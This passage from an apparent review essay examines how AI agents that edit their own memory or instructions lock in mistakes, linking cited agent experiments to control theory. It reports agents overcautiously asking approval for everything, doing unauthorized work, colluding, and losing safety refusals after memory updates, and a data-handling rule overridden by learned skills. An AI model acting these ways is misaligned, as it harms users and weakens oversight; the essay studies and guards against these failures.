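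Agents failed downstream in 68.1% of runs where they had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where they hadn't. This difference doesn't establish that saving the claim caused the failures, because the agents chose which claims to save. Comparing saved and unsaved runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 points to 28.4, so differences between tasks explain only a little of it. But an agent that is more easily persuaded on a particular run might be more likely both to save the claim and to repeat it later.

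In 38.8% of runs, the agent's notes gave the claim more authority than the user had, presenting it as a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure for future use. In 25.0%, the notes omitted that the claim came from the user. These figures are approximate because a model made the judgments, separately from the automatic check for saved claims. These changes matter for lock-in because a later editor needs to know how weak the original evidence was. An editor who reads "Reports must not contain tables" has less reason to question the rule than one who reads "The user said once that she dislikes tables."

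The user's phrasing had more effect on whether a claim was saved than on its later use. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that the user presented as a written note, but only 23% of those presented as a passing opinion. Saved claims also affected later questions from a different domain, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

Newer models mostly failed less often. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. Under OpenClaw, it fell from 76.2% with MiniMax-M2.7 to 36.5% with MiniMax-M3, but rose slightly from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3.

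| Models | Failure with a saved claim | Failure without one | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generations | 75.9% | 47.3% | 28.6 points | 1.6 |
| Latest generations | 40.8% | 16.8% | 24.0 points | 2.4 |

Mao and colleagues emphasize the higher ratio and conclude that the remaining risk has moved into memory, but the gap in percentage points shrank slightly. The latest models also saved claims in fewer runs (10.1% to 29.6%, down from 18.4% to 62.1%), so both steps towards a lasting mistake have become less common.

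### Lessons from easy successes

In earlier experiments, agents picked up bad habits from records of their own success. Some of these experiments changed the models' weights, and others changed only the text in the prompt, which is the relevant case here.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They then kept the weights fixed, gave each model up to five easy problems, added its choices and rewards to the prompt, and tested it on hard problems.

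Rewards were assigned automatically. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units, and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2. The tool therefore reduced the reward on easy problems that the model could solve alone, but on hard ones it increased the average reward if it raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before | After five easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems, before | After five easy problems |
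|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

DPO and GRPO are methods of training a model towards preferred behavior. Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original model and ended slightly less accurate. Tool use fell substantially in all three Qwen models, while accuracy fluctuated. With DPO, for instance, accuracy was 43.3% after two easy problems and 52.2% after three.

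In the mathematics experiment, easy problems made tool use look wasteful, and the models applied that lesson to hard problems, which were missing from their recorded history. Han, Xiong and colleagues describe the change as a self-reinforcing tipping point, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It did not then give the models the rewards from the hard problems, so it cannot show whether those rewards would have led them to use the tool again.

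The paper's second experiment comes closer to lock-in. Eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude, and each saw what the others had done and earned. If enough of them colluded, their capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. Early successes encouraged more collusion over the three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, while early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. With a threshold of four, training against collusion had lowered the starting rate from 76.8% to 57.1% using DPO and to 35.7% using GRPO, but collusion later rebounded. Again, only the history in the prompt changed during the rounds.

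*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also separates changes to a model's weights from changes to its memory. In one set of experiments, models updated their weights by training on tasks they had generated, which made them less safe. In another, the weights stayed fixed and only memory changed.

In the memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful-code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of requests that produced such code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Many of the requests it no longer refused therefore still failed. The strategies were about fixing software, and the repair tasks evidently gave the agent little reason to preserve its habit of refusing.

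In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote records of past actions and feedback by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time repeated actions that had earned good feedback earlier but harmed the user or the business in the new case. One medical agent had learned that reassurance and deep breathing worked well, and offered them to a user who had been shot. The results were similar when the researchers simulated the past interactions instead of writing them.

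The paper also describes a different trap, using the example of a customer service agent that learns to offer refunds nobody has requested. Part of the problem could be incomplete learning, since an agent that refunds everybody never discovers how many customers would have accepted an explanation instead. But more data might not fix it. The ratings come from customers, not from the shop that pays for the refunds, so if refunds do earn the best ratings, even a perfect experiment would confirm the habit.

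### Can the agent unlearn it?

How permanent a habit is depends on whether something outside the habit can restore the missing evidence. Mao and colleagues tested several corrections, all with MiniMax-M3. Because they changed the treatment themselves, their results are better causal evidence than the comparison of saved and unsaved claims.

| Correction before the new chat | Failure under Hermes-Agent | Failure under OpenClaw |
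|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent receives an instruction to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

These figures cover new chats in the same domain as the claim, after two turns of correction. Taking the claim back in conversation helped least, perhaps because doing so doesn't necessarily change the file used in the next chat. Distrusting all notes helped most, but it may also make an agent give less weight to correct notes.

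Editing reduced the failure rate across all domains from 35.3% to 29.9% under Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% under OpenClaw. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, so deletion alone cannot explain the improvement. The agents may have kept the claims but added corrections or sources.

An instruction not to save the claim reduced failure by more than the drop in saving would predict. Under Hermes-Agent, it reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs and failure from 35.3% to 29.3%, a drop of 6 points. The baseline figures imply failure rates of about 53% with a saved claim and 30% without one, so saving 8.6 fewer claims per hundred runs should have reduced failure by only about 2 points. The same calculation for OpenClaw predicts a drop of 1.6 points, but the actual drop was 6.6. The instruction evidently also changed how much the remaining notes affected failure,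 and those notes did present the claim with less authority. A milder warning reduced failure by only about 2 points under either framework.

These results show that a mistaken note is not permanent if somebody knows to correct it. But each test ended after one new chat, and the correction or warning came from the scripted user or the researchers, not from the agent. In the loops that cause incomplete learning, nobody has a reason to correct or warn the agent. For example, a user who has stopped asking for charts will not think of editing the note about them.

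Replacing the model might also help, since the newest models did much better in the benchmark. But every model there wrote its own notes, so Mao and colleagues did not test whether a newer model would question confidently worded, unsourced rules left by an older one.

New tasks can reverse a habit quickly when they provide clear feedback. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, fifty tasks that penalized needless questions undid most of what the agent had learned about asking questions from fifty earlier tasks. New tasks can also expose a habit without correcting it, as when Wang and colleagues' agents did work that the user had not authorized.

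Small changes in the true value of θ may not be enough to correct a false estimate. Keskin and Zeevi repeated their simulation with the true value cycling between 2.5 and 4.5, and 20% of runs still converged to the false estimate of 1. They proved that the risk remains under moderate fluctuation, but that the controller escapes the false estimate if the true value moves away from it fast enough. The response to a control x is θ times x, so when θ is large enough, even a tiny control produces a response that stands out from the noise.

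An agent that asks for approval before every action could escape the habit in a similar way. While the user is at her desk, each approval takes her only a few seconds. When she goes on leave for two weeks, the agent gets nothing done, and she returns with a complaint that the editor cannot mistake for ordinary dissatisfaction.

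## Learning by deliberate experiment

An agent that asks for approval before every action may lose the habit by chance, such as when its user goes on leave, or it could deliberately try something different. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum gave the idea of deliberate experiment its standard form in 1960. He called it *dual control* because every action affects both the system now and what the controller will know later. The best action minimizes the sum of its immediate loss and the expected future losses, which depend on that later knowledge.

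### Caution and probing

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through the simplest case. The next deviation is x + b u plus noise, where x is the present deviation and u is the control. The controller doesn't know b, but has an average estimate μ with variance σ². If control itself costs nothing, two rules are

certainty equivalence: u = −x/μ

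caution: u = −μ x/(μ² + σ²)

The cautious rule minimizes the expected square of the next deviation, so it makes smaller adjustments when uncertainty is greater. The table shows one step of each rule, with x, μ and the noise variance all equal to 1.

| Variance of b before | Control under certainty equivalence | Variance after | Cautious control | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
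| 9 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 8.3 |
| 99 | −1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 98 |

In the last row, leaving noise aside, certainty equivalence gives an expected squared deviation of 99, compared with 1 for doing nothing and 0.99 for caution. But the cautious controller learns almost nothing from its tiny control, so it stays just as uncertain and its next control is just as small. Engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. Klenske and Hennig describe a controller that never learns or acts, but this is strictly true only in the limit of infinite uncertainty. In the last row, the controller would start learning again if noise pushed the deviation to about 10, because its control would then be −0.1, which is enough to halve the variance.

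*Probing* means accepting a worse result now to gain information. Suppose b is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the deviation is 3, the noise has a variance of 1 and two steps remain. The cautious controller's average estimate of b is zero, so it does nothing, and the expected squared deviations are 10 and then 11, for a total of 21. A first control of 1.5 raises the first figure to 12.25, but the result indicates the correct sign of b 93% of the time, which lowers the second figure to about 2.9 and the total to about 15.1.

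Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming finds the best action in principle. The method starts at the last step, where learning has no further use and caution is optimal, and works backwards. But it must plan for every belief the controller might come to hold. For n unknowns, a Gaussian belief consists of n averages and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, so an agent with 17 skills of unknown effect would need 170 numbers. Even with one unknown and two steps, Klenske and Hennig can compute the expected cost only by sampling.

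Exact solutions exist for a few special classes of system, including those in Rantzer's *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (2025). *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) solves another class, in which the best control sometimes includes a random component purely for learning. The general problem remains hard. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) proved that standard algorithms converge for a linear problem with no limits on the controls, but only after replacing the Gaussian noise with a simpler kind that has the same mean and variance. They leave open how closely the solution to this simplified problem matches the solution to the original.

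### A timid agent

An agent that asks about everything may be in the same position as the cautious controller, though this parallel is an inference. In an example with invented numbers, asking causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and a mistake causes 10. The agent doesn't know whether acting alone would go wrong on 2% of tasks or on 30%, and it considers both equally likely. The expected annoyance from acting alone is therefore 1.6 units per task, compared with 1 for asking, so an agent that weighs one task at a time will always ask. Uncertainty is enough to get this agent stuck, whereas the agent with two versions of its instructions got stuck after an unlucky first rating, in 18% of cases.

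Over 1,000 tasks, always asking results in a loss of 1,000 units. The agent could instead act alone on the first 20 tasks, at an average extra loss of 12 units, and continue acting alone only if it made at most one mistake. If its true mistake rate is 2%, it passes this test 94% of the time and then saves 0.8 units per task. If the rate is 30%, it passes less than 1% of the time. On average, the trial saves about 350 units. But the agent has to hear about each mistake. If users reported the outcome of only 1% of tasks, collecting 20 reports would take about 2,000 tasks, twice the whole period.

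Hedging has a similar effect. If an agent doesn't know whether a user prefers brief or detailed reports and always sends both versions, she can always use one of them, so her ratings never show which one she wanted. However, a question can be a good probe if it asks about more than the current task. By asking "Should I send reports like this without checking?", the agent could learn from one reply what it wouldn't learn from a hundred requests for approval.

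### The price in the best-studied case

Theorists have measured the performance lost to probing most precisely for the *linear-quadratic regulator*, in which the system is linear and the penalty depends on squared deviations and squared controls. They measure *regret*, the total penalty over T steps minus the total that the best controller would have incurred if it had known the system from the start.

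Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a short argument for how much probing is enough. The controller acts on its current estimates and adds random noise of variance s² to every control. The noise costs about s² per step, or T s² in total. After T steps the estimates are off by about 1/(s√T), and the cost per step of a wrong estimate is proportional to its square, which adds about 1/s² in total. Leaving out constants,

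regret ≈ T s² + 1/s²

This is smallest when s² = 1/√T, which gives a regret of 2√T.

| Steps, T | Best noise variance, s² | Regret | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

So the controller should never stop probing, but it should probe more and more gently.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that regret must in general grow at least as fast as the square root of T, whatever the algorithm. Other researchers had conjectured that a better method might reduce it to a power of log T. That isn't possible in general because a nearly optimal controller follows a nearly fixed rule, and a fixed rule doesn't produce data that can separate a from b. The controller therefore has to depart from the rule it estimates to be best to rule out systems that would require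 a different one.

A system with 10 state variables and 2 controls has 120 unknown coefficients, but the controller has to probe in only 20 directions, because ordinary noise in the system reveals the rest with little added regret. Over T time steps, the regret grows as √(d² n T) for n state variables and d controls, so doubling the number of controls doubles the regret. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) directs exploration towards whatever is most uncertain, but by Simchowitz and Foster's theorem, better-directed exploration cannot in general make regret grow more slowly than √T.

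The assumptions behind these results do not hold for rated agents. The controller knows its cost function and sees the state of the system at every step, whereas an agent's owner has to learn what users want from ratings, which most sessions lack. The results also assume that the controller starts with settings that keep the system stable. In *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026) list that requirement as a barrier to practical use, along with the need for exploration, which safety may limit. Their own method keeps the system stable without either, but it covers only certain systems.

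The most important difference is that small probes add little loss only because the losses are squared. A control that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, but an agent either sends an email or doesn't, so it can't make that probe smaller. If losses were proportional to the error instead, small probes and small estimation errors would both add more loss. Balancing the two as Mania and colleagues do would then give a regret of 2T^(3/4), or about 63,000 instead of 2,000 after a million steps.

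The editor's model of its users will also be wrong in some respects. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024) show in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* that when a controller's model cannot represent the true system, their bound on regret gains a term proportional to the number of time steps T. More data cannot remove this term, because the controller is fitting the wrong kind of model.

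### Serving a second version at random

An agent's owner can run an experiment by giving a randomly chosen share of sessions a second version of the instructions. Because the assignment is random, the version a session gets does not depend on the user or the task. In the earlier example, by contrast, asking was tied to client work.

Deliberate experiments need many sessions. Telling 75% approval from 70% takes 1,250 ratings of each version if both get equal numbers of ratings. If an owner tries an alternative in 5% of sessions and users rate 1% of sessions, collecting 1,250 ratings of the alternative takes 2.5 million sessions. But the current version gets 19 times as many ratings, so the estimate of its approval is precise enough that about 620 ratings of the alternative will do, which halves the wait.

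| Share of sessions with the alternative | Ratings of the alternative needed | Total sessions | Sessions with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,250 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 20% | 750 | 380,000 | 75,000 |
| 5% | 620 | 1.25 million | 62,000 |
| 1% | 590 | 5.9 million | 59,000 |

Using the alternative in 5% of sessions instead of 50% halves the number of sessions exposed to it but makes the trial five times as long. Lowering the share below 5% barely reduces the number of exposed sessions any further. If the alternative were 5 points worse than the current version, the 5% trial would disappoint users in about 3,100 extra sessions. Only a product with many users can run such a trial, since one person with ten sessions a day would take more than 300 years to finish it.

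A *bandit* method adjusts each version's share according to its results so far and how uncertain those results are. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies this approach to choosing among six system prompts. Its feedback is whether the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, so every trial has an immediate result. An agent that learns from user ratings would rarely get that.

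Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran live trials on Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, a group of AI agents analyzed recent conversations and proposed new system prompts. The researchers then tested one to three of these against the current prompt for about 48 hours. They avoided the shortage of ratings by measuring whether users returned the next day, which the system logs for everyone.

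Seven cycles produced a winner, but only two passed the 95% threshold on their own. Multiplying the winners' gains together overestimates the rise in retention, at 29.4%, because a prompt that wins a noisy comparison has probably been lucky. If three candidates are exactly as good as the current prompt, the best-looking one will still appear better by 0.85 standard errors on average. After correcting for this *winner's curse*, Zhu and colleagues estimated a gain of 13.2%, and the 95% band for the cumulative gain excluded zero from the fifth cycle onwards.

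The experiment is good evidence that a series of inconclusive trials can add up to a real improvement in the chosen measure. The calculation assumes that the cycles are independent, but the same users may appear in several. Returning the next day is also only a proxy for getting better. Zhu and colleagues cite an association between use of Ash and improvement in symptoms, but people who are improving may be more willing to keep using it. Zhu and colleagues also leave open whether such a loop eventually converges or oscillates.

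### Getting more from each judgment

Showing a user two results side by side can be more efficient than collecting separate ratings. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) describes an early method for doing this. A neural network predicts how good each candidate prompt is. The method picks the prompt with the highest prediction and a second prompt that could still turn out to be very good, given the uncertainty in its prediction. The user chooses between the two responses, and the network is retrained on all the choices so far. Each comparison is a simple form of dual control, because the first prompt is chosen to give the user a good response now and the second mainly to improve the network's predictions.

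The saving depends on how often the two versions fail on the same tasks. Suppose the approval rates are again 70% and 75%, and the user has a preference only when exactly one result is good enough. If the versions fail independently, the owner needs about 1,250 comparisons, half as many user judgments as collecting 1,250 ratings for each version. If the better version succeeds on every task where the other does, about 160 comparisons are enough. This method works when the agent can show the user both results, such as two drafts of an email, but not for actions it can take only once, such as sending the email.

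Later work replaced the user with a model. The Prompt Duel Optimizer (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*) pairs a prompt that could plausibly beat most of the others with an opponent that might still beat it. A judge model picks the winner on stored tasks that have no answer key. On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, this method found more accurate prompts than the other methods that didn't use answer keys.

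Careful choice of comparisons could not make up for a poor judge. Wu and colleagues gave the method 20 prompts of known accuracy for each of three tasks. It found the best prompt by the fourth round when the judge was perfect. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge, it came close on two tasks, but on recognizing geometric shapes its chosen prompt stayed between sixth and eighth place. A stronger judge model helped. Experiments fix a lack of variety in the evidence, but a judge or user with a consistent bias will still lead the search to the wrong prompt.

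An owner can also ask users for ratings in the sessions where they would be most informative. Many edits affect only a few sessions, and ratings from the rest only add noise. For example, an edit might raise overall approval from 70% to 75% by changing one session in ten, where approval rises from 20% to 70%. Detecting the improvement takes 1,250 ratings per version if they come from all sessions, but only about a dozen if they come from the affected ones. Asking for a rating after those sessions would be well worth the interruption. The owner must pick the sessions by the kind of task, because picking them by how well the work went would bias the comparison.

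Replaying old tasks lets an owner test a change without exposing users to it. The owner runs both versions on stored requests in a copy of the agent's environment and compares the results. The owner can also alter the requests to create cases missing from the log. For example, an owner could take a file that contains a task and change the request from "do what this says" to "tell me what this says" to get the row that separated the two rules for unauthorized tasks. But old logs contain none of the tasks that users have stopped bringing, and a replay cannot show how a user would have reacted. Replay therefore works best for screening changes before a live trial.

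### Can ordinary variety replace experiments?

The main objection to deliberate experiments is that an agent may learn enough without them, because users and tasks already vary. Theorists have studied this for *contextual bandits*, problems where the best option depends on features of the user and the task. In linear models, a *greedy* agent, which always picks the option with the highest estimated payoff, can learn without deliberate experiments if the features vary enough.

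In an invented example, z measures how rushed a user is, from −1 to 1. Users approve of 60 + 20z percent of brief reports and 60 − 20z percent of detailed ones. The greedy agent sends brief reports to rushed users and detailed reports to the others. If bad luck lowers its estimate for detailed reports by 10 points, it still sends them to everyone with z below −0.25, and those users' ratings correct the mistake. If the estimate falls by 50 points, brief reports look better for every user, and the agent never sends a detailed report again. The agent can recover only if the error is below 40 points, the largest gap in approval between the two kinds of report. Greedy learning is therefore safe only when differences between users are larger than the agent's likely mistakes.

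In general, let x be the list of features. A sufficient condition is that for some positive number c and every vector v,

E[x xᵀ; xᵀv ≥ 0] ≥ c I

The expectation counts only the cases in which xᵀv is at least zero, so the cases assigned to an option must vary in every direction, whatever the current estimates are. The condition fails if one feature is constant, such as a fixed advantage of one option for everybody, because some v then excludes every case. Replacing one set of instructions with another for all users is a choice with such a feature, so variety among the users does not make the condition hold.

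The objection is stronger when the agent starts with part of the answer. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that regret in linear-quadratic control can fall from √T to a power of log T if the controller is given either a or b in advance. They extend this result to other cases where the initial and best controllers provide enough variety by themselves. An editor has a similar advantage if its model already encodes the rule that agents should check for authorization.

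Language models also vary their behavior by chance. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested asked for missing details in 4 to 6% of attempts before any learning, roughly the share of sessions a 5% trial would use. If the agent asked at random, its ordinary sessions could serve as that trial. But a model probably asks more often when a request looks confusing, and confusing requests may get worse ratings whether or not it asks. An owner can avoid this problem by running the agent several times on the same stored request and comparing the attempts in which it asked with those in which it did not.

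An owner can skip live probing when the instructions already have the agent behave differently with similar users and tasks, and each kind of behavior keeps getting feedback. Skipping it is riskier for a blanket rule, and riskier still for a prohibition, because the agent stops doing the prohibited thing and so gets no ratings that could show the prohibition is a mistake.

### What not to try on users

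Some behaviors should not be tested in live use, however informative the test would be. An agent should not delete files, spend money or write to outsiders without permission just to see whether its user objects. The damage may be permanent, and the outsiders never agreed to take part. An owner also should not turn off a safeguard for some users to find out whether it matters. A test environment with invented files and accounts can provide the same evidence.

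An agent can also be tested safely for whether it asks too often. Before asking, it can privately record what it would have done, and the editor can later compare that record with the user's decision. Warp's Buzz gathers similar evidence when it recommends an action and team members report what they did. After 50 matches in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that the agent would go wrong on less than 6% of similar tasks. The user has to decide without seeing the agent's choice, because otherwise a habitual click on "approve" would count as a match.

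Zhu and colleagues took several precautions with Ash, whose users may be vulnerable. Clinical experts reviewed every prompt before it reached users. A prompt that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy could not win, and the system would automatically withdraw a prompt if it began handling crises worse during a trial. The company also refused to keep a group of users on the original prompt, because its policy forbids leaving people on a prompt it strongly believes is worse. That policy is reasonable once the evidence is strong, but without such a group nobody could measure the total gain directly. By the researchers' figures, the evidence of a cumulative gain was not strong until the fifth cycle, so keeping a small comparison group until then would have been defensible.

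An ethics board found the study exempt from full review as research on records that do not identify people, and the users had opted in to providing their data. It is still an open question whether people should know that they may receive an experimental prompt. Telling users which version they have could change how they rate it. An owner can avoid this by telling everyone in advance that the agent's behavior may vary and offering a way to opt out, without announcing which sessions are part of a test.

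People who delegate work to an agent have an especially strong claim to be told about its experiments. A chatbot's user sees each experimental reply and can ignore it, but an agent may act while its user is away, and she may have planned her day expecting it to behave as it did yesterday.

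## Limits on what an edit may change

Most owners cannot run enough experiments to test every instruction, so their editors often work from poor data. Engineers face the same problem with adaptive controllers and have responded by limiting what an update may do. Five of these limits have fairly direct counterparts for an agent's instructions, although none of the theorems behind them covers text.

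| Remedy | Rule in a controller | Counterpart for instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Make no update while the error is below a threshold | Make no edit because of one weak rating |
| Freezing | Stop updating while average performance is good | Pause scheduled edits while users are satisfied |
| Projection | Move any estimate outside set limits to the nearest allowed value | Forbid changes to certain passages |
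| Leakage | Pull the estimate slightly towards a reference value at every step | Return regularly towards a trusted version |
| Slow adaptation | Keep the gain small | Make small, infrequent edits |

### Waiting for clearer errors

A dead zone ends some oscillations and also stops an estimator from reacting to errors that a disturbance could have caused. In the earlier example of drift, the true value was 1, the input was 0.01 and the disturbance was 0.04, and the estimate moved towards 5. With a dead zone of 0.05, an estimate that starts at 1 stays there, because the prediction error is only 0.04. *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) shows that, for one class of systems, every signal remains bounded and the controller reaches its goal if the disturbance stays below the level the designer allowed for.

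The same threshold can prevent the estimator from correcting for a real change. If the true value rises from 1 to 4 while the input is 0.01 and there is no disturbance, the error is only 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the estimate stays at 1. If the input then jumps to 10, the error is 30. Tsakalis proves that dead zones give no guarantee against such peaks if the system changes over time.

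For an agent, the dead zone could be a minimum number of complaints. If users complain about 20% of the work done under a sound instruction, an editor that acts on any complaint has a 67% chance of rewriting that instruction within five ratings. An editor that needs three complaints in five ratings has a 6% chance. If a bad instruction leads to complaints about 60% of the work, the second editor has a 68% chance of rewriting it within five ratings. However, collecting five ratings may take 500 sessions, so an editor should be able to act on a single complaint about a serious mistake, such as a payment to the wrong person.

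*Freezing* applies a threshold to average performance instead of a single error. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested it on an aluminum beam half a meter long. One shaker near the clamped end made the beam vibrate 20 times a second, and the controller drove a second shaker near the middle to cancel the motion at the tip. The controller tracked an average error r:

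r(k)² = γ r(k−1)² + (1 − γ) z(k−1)²

Here z is the measured error and γ sets how slowly old measurements lose their weight. The controller updates its settings only while r is at or above a threshold. In the experiment, the average covered about ten measurements, or 0.05 seconds, which is one full vibration. An ordinary dead zone would react to each measurement separately, so it would stop the updates every time the tip passed through its resting position.

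Without the rule, the controller suppressed the vibration but kept adapting until its settings drifted and the vibration returned. With the rule, the settings stayed bounded and the vibration stayed low. Paredes Salazar and Goel leave mathematical guarantees to future work. They describe the rule as ending adaptation, but in their equations adaptation resumes if the average error rises back to the threshold.

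An agent's owner could likewise pause scheduled edits while recent ratings are good and resume them after complaints. This would avoid the kind of damage that Guo and colleagues measured when models rewrote good skill files thirty times without feedback. But the owner should not treat a lack of ratings as a sign of good performance, because most poor work gets no rating. Pausing edits would also preserve a habit that users approve by reflex, such as asking before every action.

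### Fixed bounds and a pull back

*Projection* keeps estimates within limits the designer sets in advance. Radenkovic, Leininger and Lawrence (1993), in *Bursting Phenomena in the Adaptive Control of Time Varying Systems*, showed that a standard estimator with projection can keep a changing system stable without persistent excitation, as long as the system changes slowly enough.

The protection depends on how tight the limits are. For the drift example, Tsakalis's worst-case error is the largest input times the greatest distance between the true value and any allowed one, plus the largest disturbance. If the true value is 1, the input can reach 10 and the disturbance 0.04, the worst-case error is 40.04 with an allowed range of 0 to 5 and 10.04 with a range of 0 to 2. But if the true value is 3, the narrower range excludes it, and the error at an input of 10 is at least 10 however good the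 data, unless the disturbance offsets part of it.

The textual version of projection is a passage that the editor cannot change, such as "Never email a client without approval." An owner could use SkillDiff's tags to choose some of these passages. The editor can still undermine a locked passage by adding a line elsewhere, such as one that treats last week's approval as sufficient. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a fixed note about treating documents as data failed almost half the time when learned skills conflicted with it. Hermes-Agent's pinning is weaker still because it prevents deletion but not rewriting.

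*Leakage* keeps a controller's internal estimates bounded by adding a small pull towards a reference value, often zero. Engineers call one common version σ-modification, after the symbol for the strength of the pull. In simulations in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a controller without leakage regulated its output very well under a persistent disturbance, but its internal estimates grew without limit.

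Its cost is bias. An earlier formula for the asking rate included a pull of strength k towards the model's own habit, p. Leakage adds a pull of strength s towards a trusted version's rate, r:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a* − a(t)) + k × (p − a(t)) + s × (r − a(t))

In the earlier example, the user wanted questions on 20% of tasks, the model habitually asked them on 50%, and rare feedback (g = 0.01, k = 0.05) left the rate at 45%. Adding a pull of strength s = 0.1 toward a trusted version that asks on 25% of tasks lowers the rate to 32.5%. But the same pull resists legitimate change. If the user now wants questions on only 10% of tasks and gives plenty of feedback (g = 0.2), the rate settles at 15%, even if the model's habit has no effect.

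According to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), a designer who uses leakage can no longer expect the estimate to approach the true value. The bound on the remaining error also depends on that unknown value, so the designer cannot calculate the bound in advance.

*Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that leakage alone can cause the bursts that engineers hoped to prevent. A simple system suggests how these bursts start. If deviations grow by 20% per step without control, the controller needs a setting above 0.2 to shrink them. Once they have shrunk, the error is too small to hold the setting in place, and leakage pulls it back towards zero. When the setting drops below 0.2, deviations grow again until the error is large enough to push the setting back up.

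An agent could go through a similar cycle if its owner restored the original instructions every month. Each reset would also remove what the agent had learned about a client's invoices, and the complaints it had learned from would return. Moving the instructions towards a recent version that users have tested would do less damage than restoring the originals.

*Slow adaptation* averages out noise and gives an owner time to notice a problem, but it does not limit how much the instructions can eventually change. An editor that replaces a random 2% of a file's lines each day leaves only about 36% of the original after 50 days. Tsakalis notes that bursts can also occur with small gains.

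Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive the cost of a single small update to an agent that already does its old tasks as well as it can. If the update has size η, the loss on those tasks rises by about

½ h η²

where h measures how sensitive the old tasks are to a change in that direction. Halving the update therefore cuts its damage to a quarter. But under the same formula, ten updates of 0.1 in one direction do as much damage in total as a single update of 1. The direction also matters, since an update does no damage, to this approximation, if h is zero. The derivation assumes that performance varies smoothly with the agent's settings, which is doubtful for text.

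### Bounded behavior can still be wrong

These limits mostly guarantee that some quantity stays within a range, not that the agent behaves well. Tsakalis describes modified controllers whose signals all stay bounded but whose errors keep bursting, with large peaks despite a small average. Kuznetsov and Piccardi (1994), in *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system*, analyzed a simple controller with leakage. All its signals stayed bounded, as the theory predicts, but a periodic disturbance or target could make its behavior chaotic.

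*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (2023) presents a controller with a stronger guarantee for some systems. The controller combines a dead zone with extra damping and adjusts only one number. It can hold deviations below any small level the designer chooses, even if nobody knows how large the disturbances are. The guarantee requires the controller to measure the deviation, but an agent has no measurement of how far it is from what users want.

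Suppose an owner can keep an agent's asking rate between 10% and 30%, and the user wants 20%. The agent could still swing between those limits every week or stay at 30% for years. The limits would prevent the worst outcomes, such as an agent that never asks, but only feedback could bring the rate to 20%.

### Penalties for changing too much

Yu and colleagues turned the idea of limiting change into a method they call Capability-Preserving Evolution. Instead of choosing the version R that does best on new tasks, the editor tries to minimize

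loss on new tasks + λ × Ω(R, previous version)

where Ω measures how much the new version departs from what made the previous one work, and λ sets how heavily that departure counts. Because the formula compares each version only with the one before, it slows change without limiting the total. The main experiment used a fixed reference instead, which makes it closer to leakage.

In one experiment, a system called EvoAgentX built a workflow for simple customer service tasks, then repeatedly revised it after it failed on complex ones. One branch of revisions had no restrictions, while in the other the editor's prompt also listed the original workflow's main goals, output rules and ways of avoiding failure. The feedback came from automatic task checks rather than users.

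| Editor | Tasks | No restrictions | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
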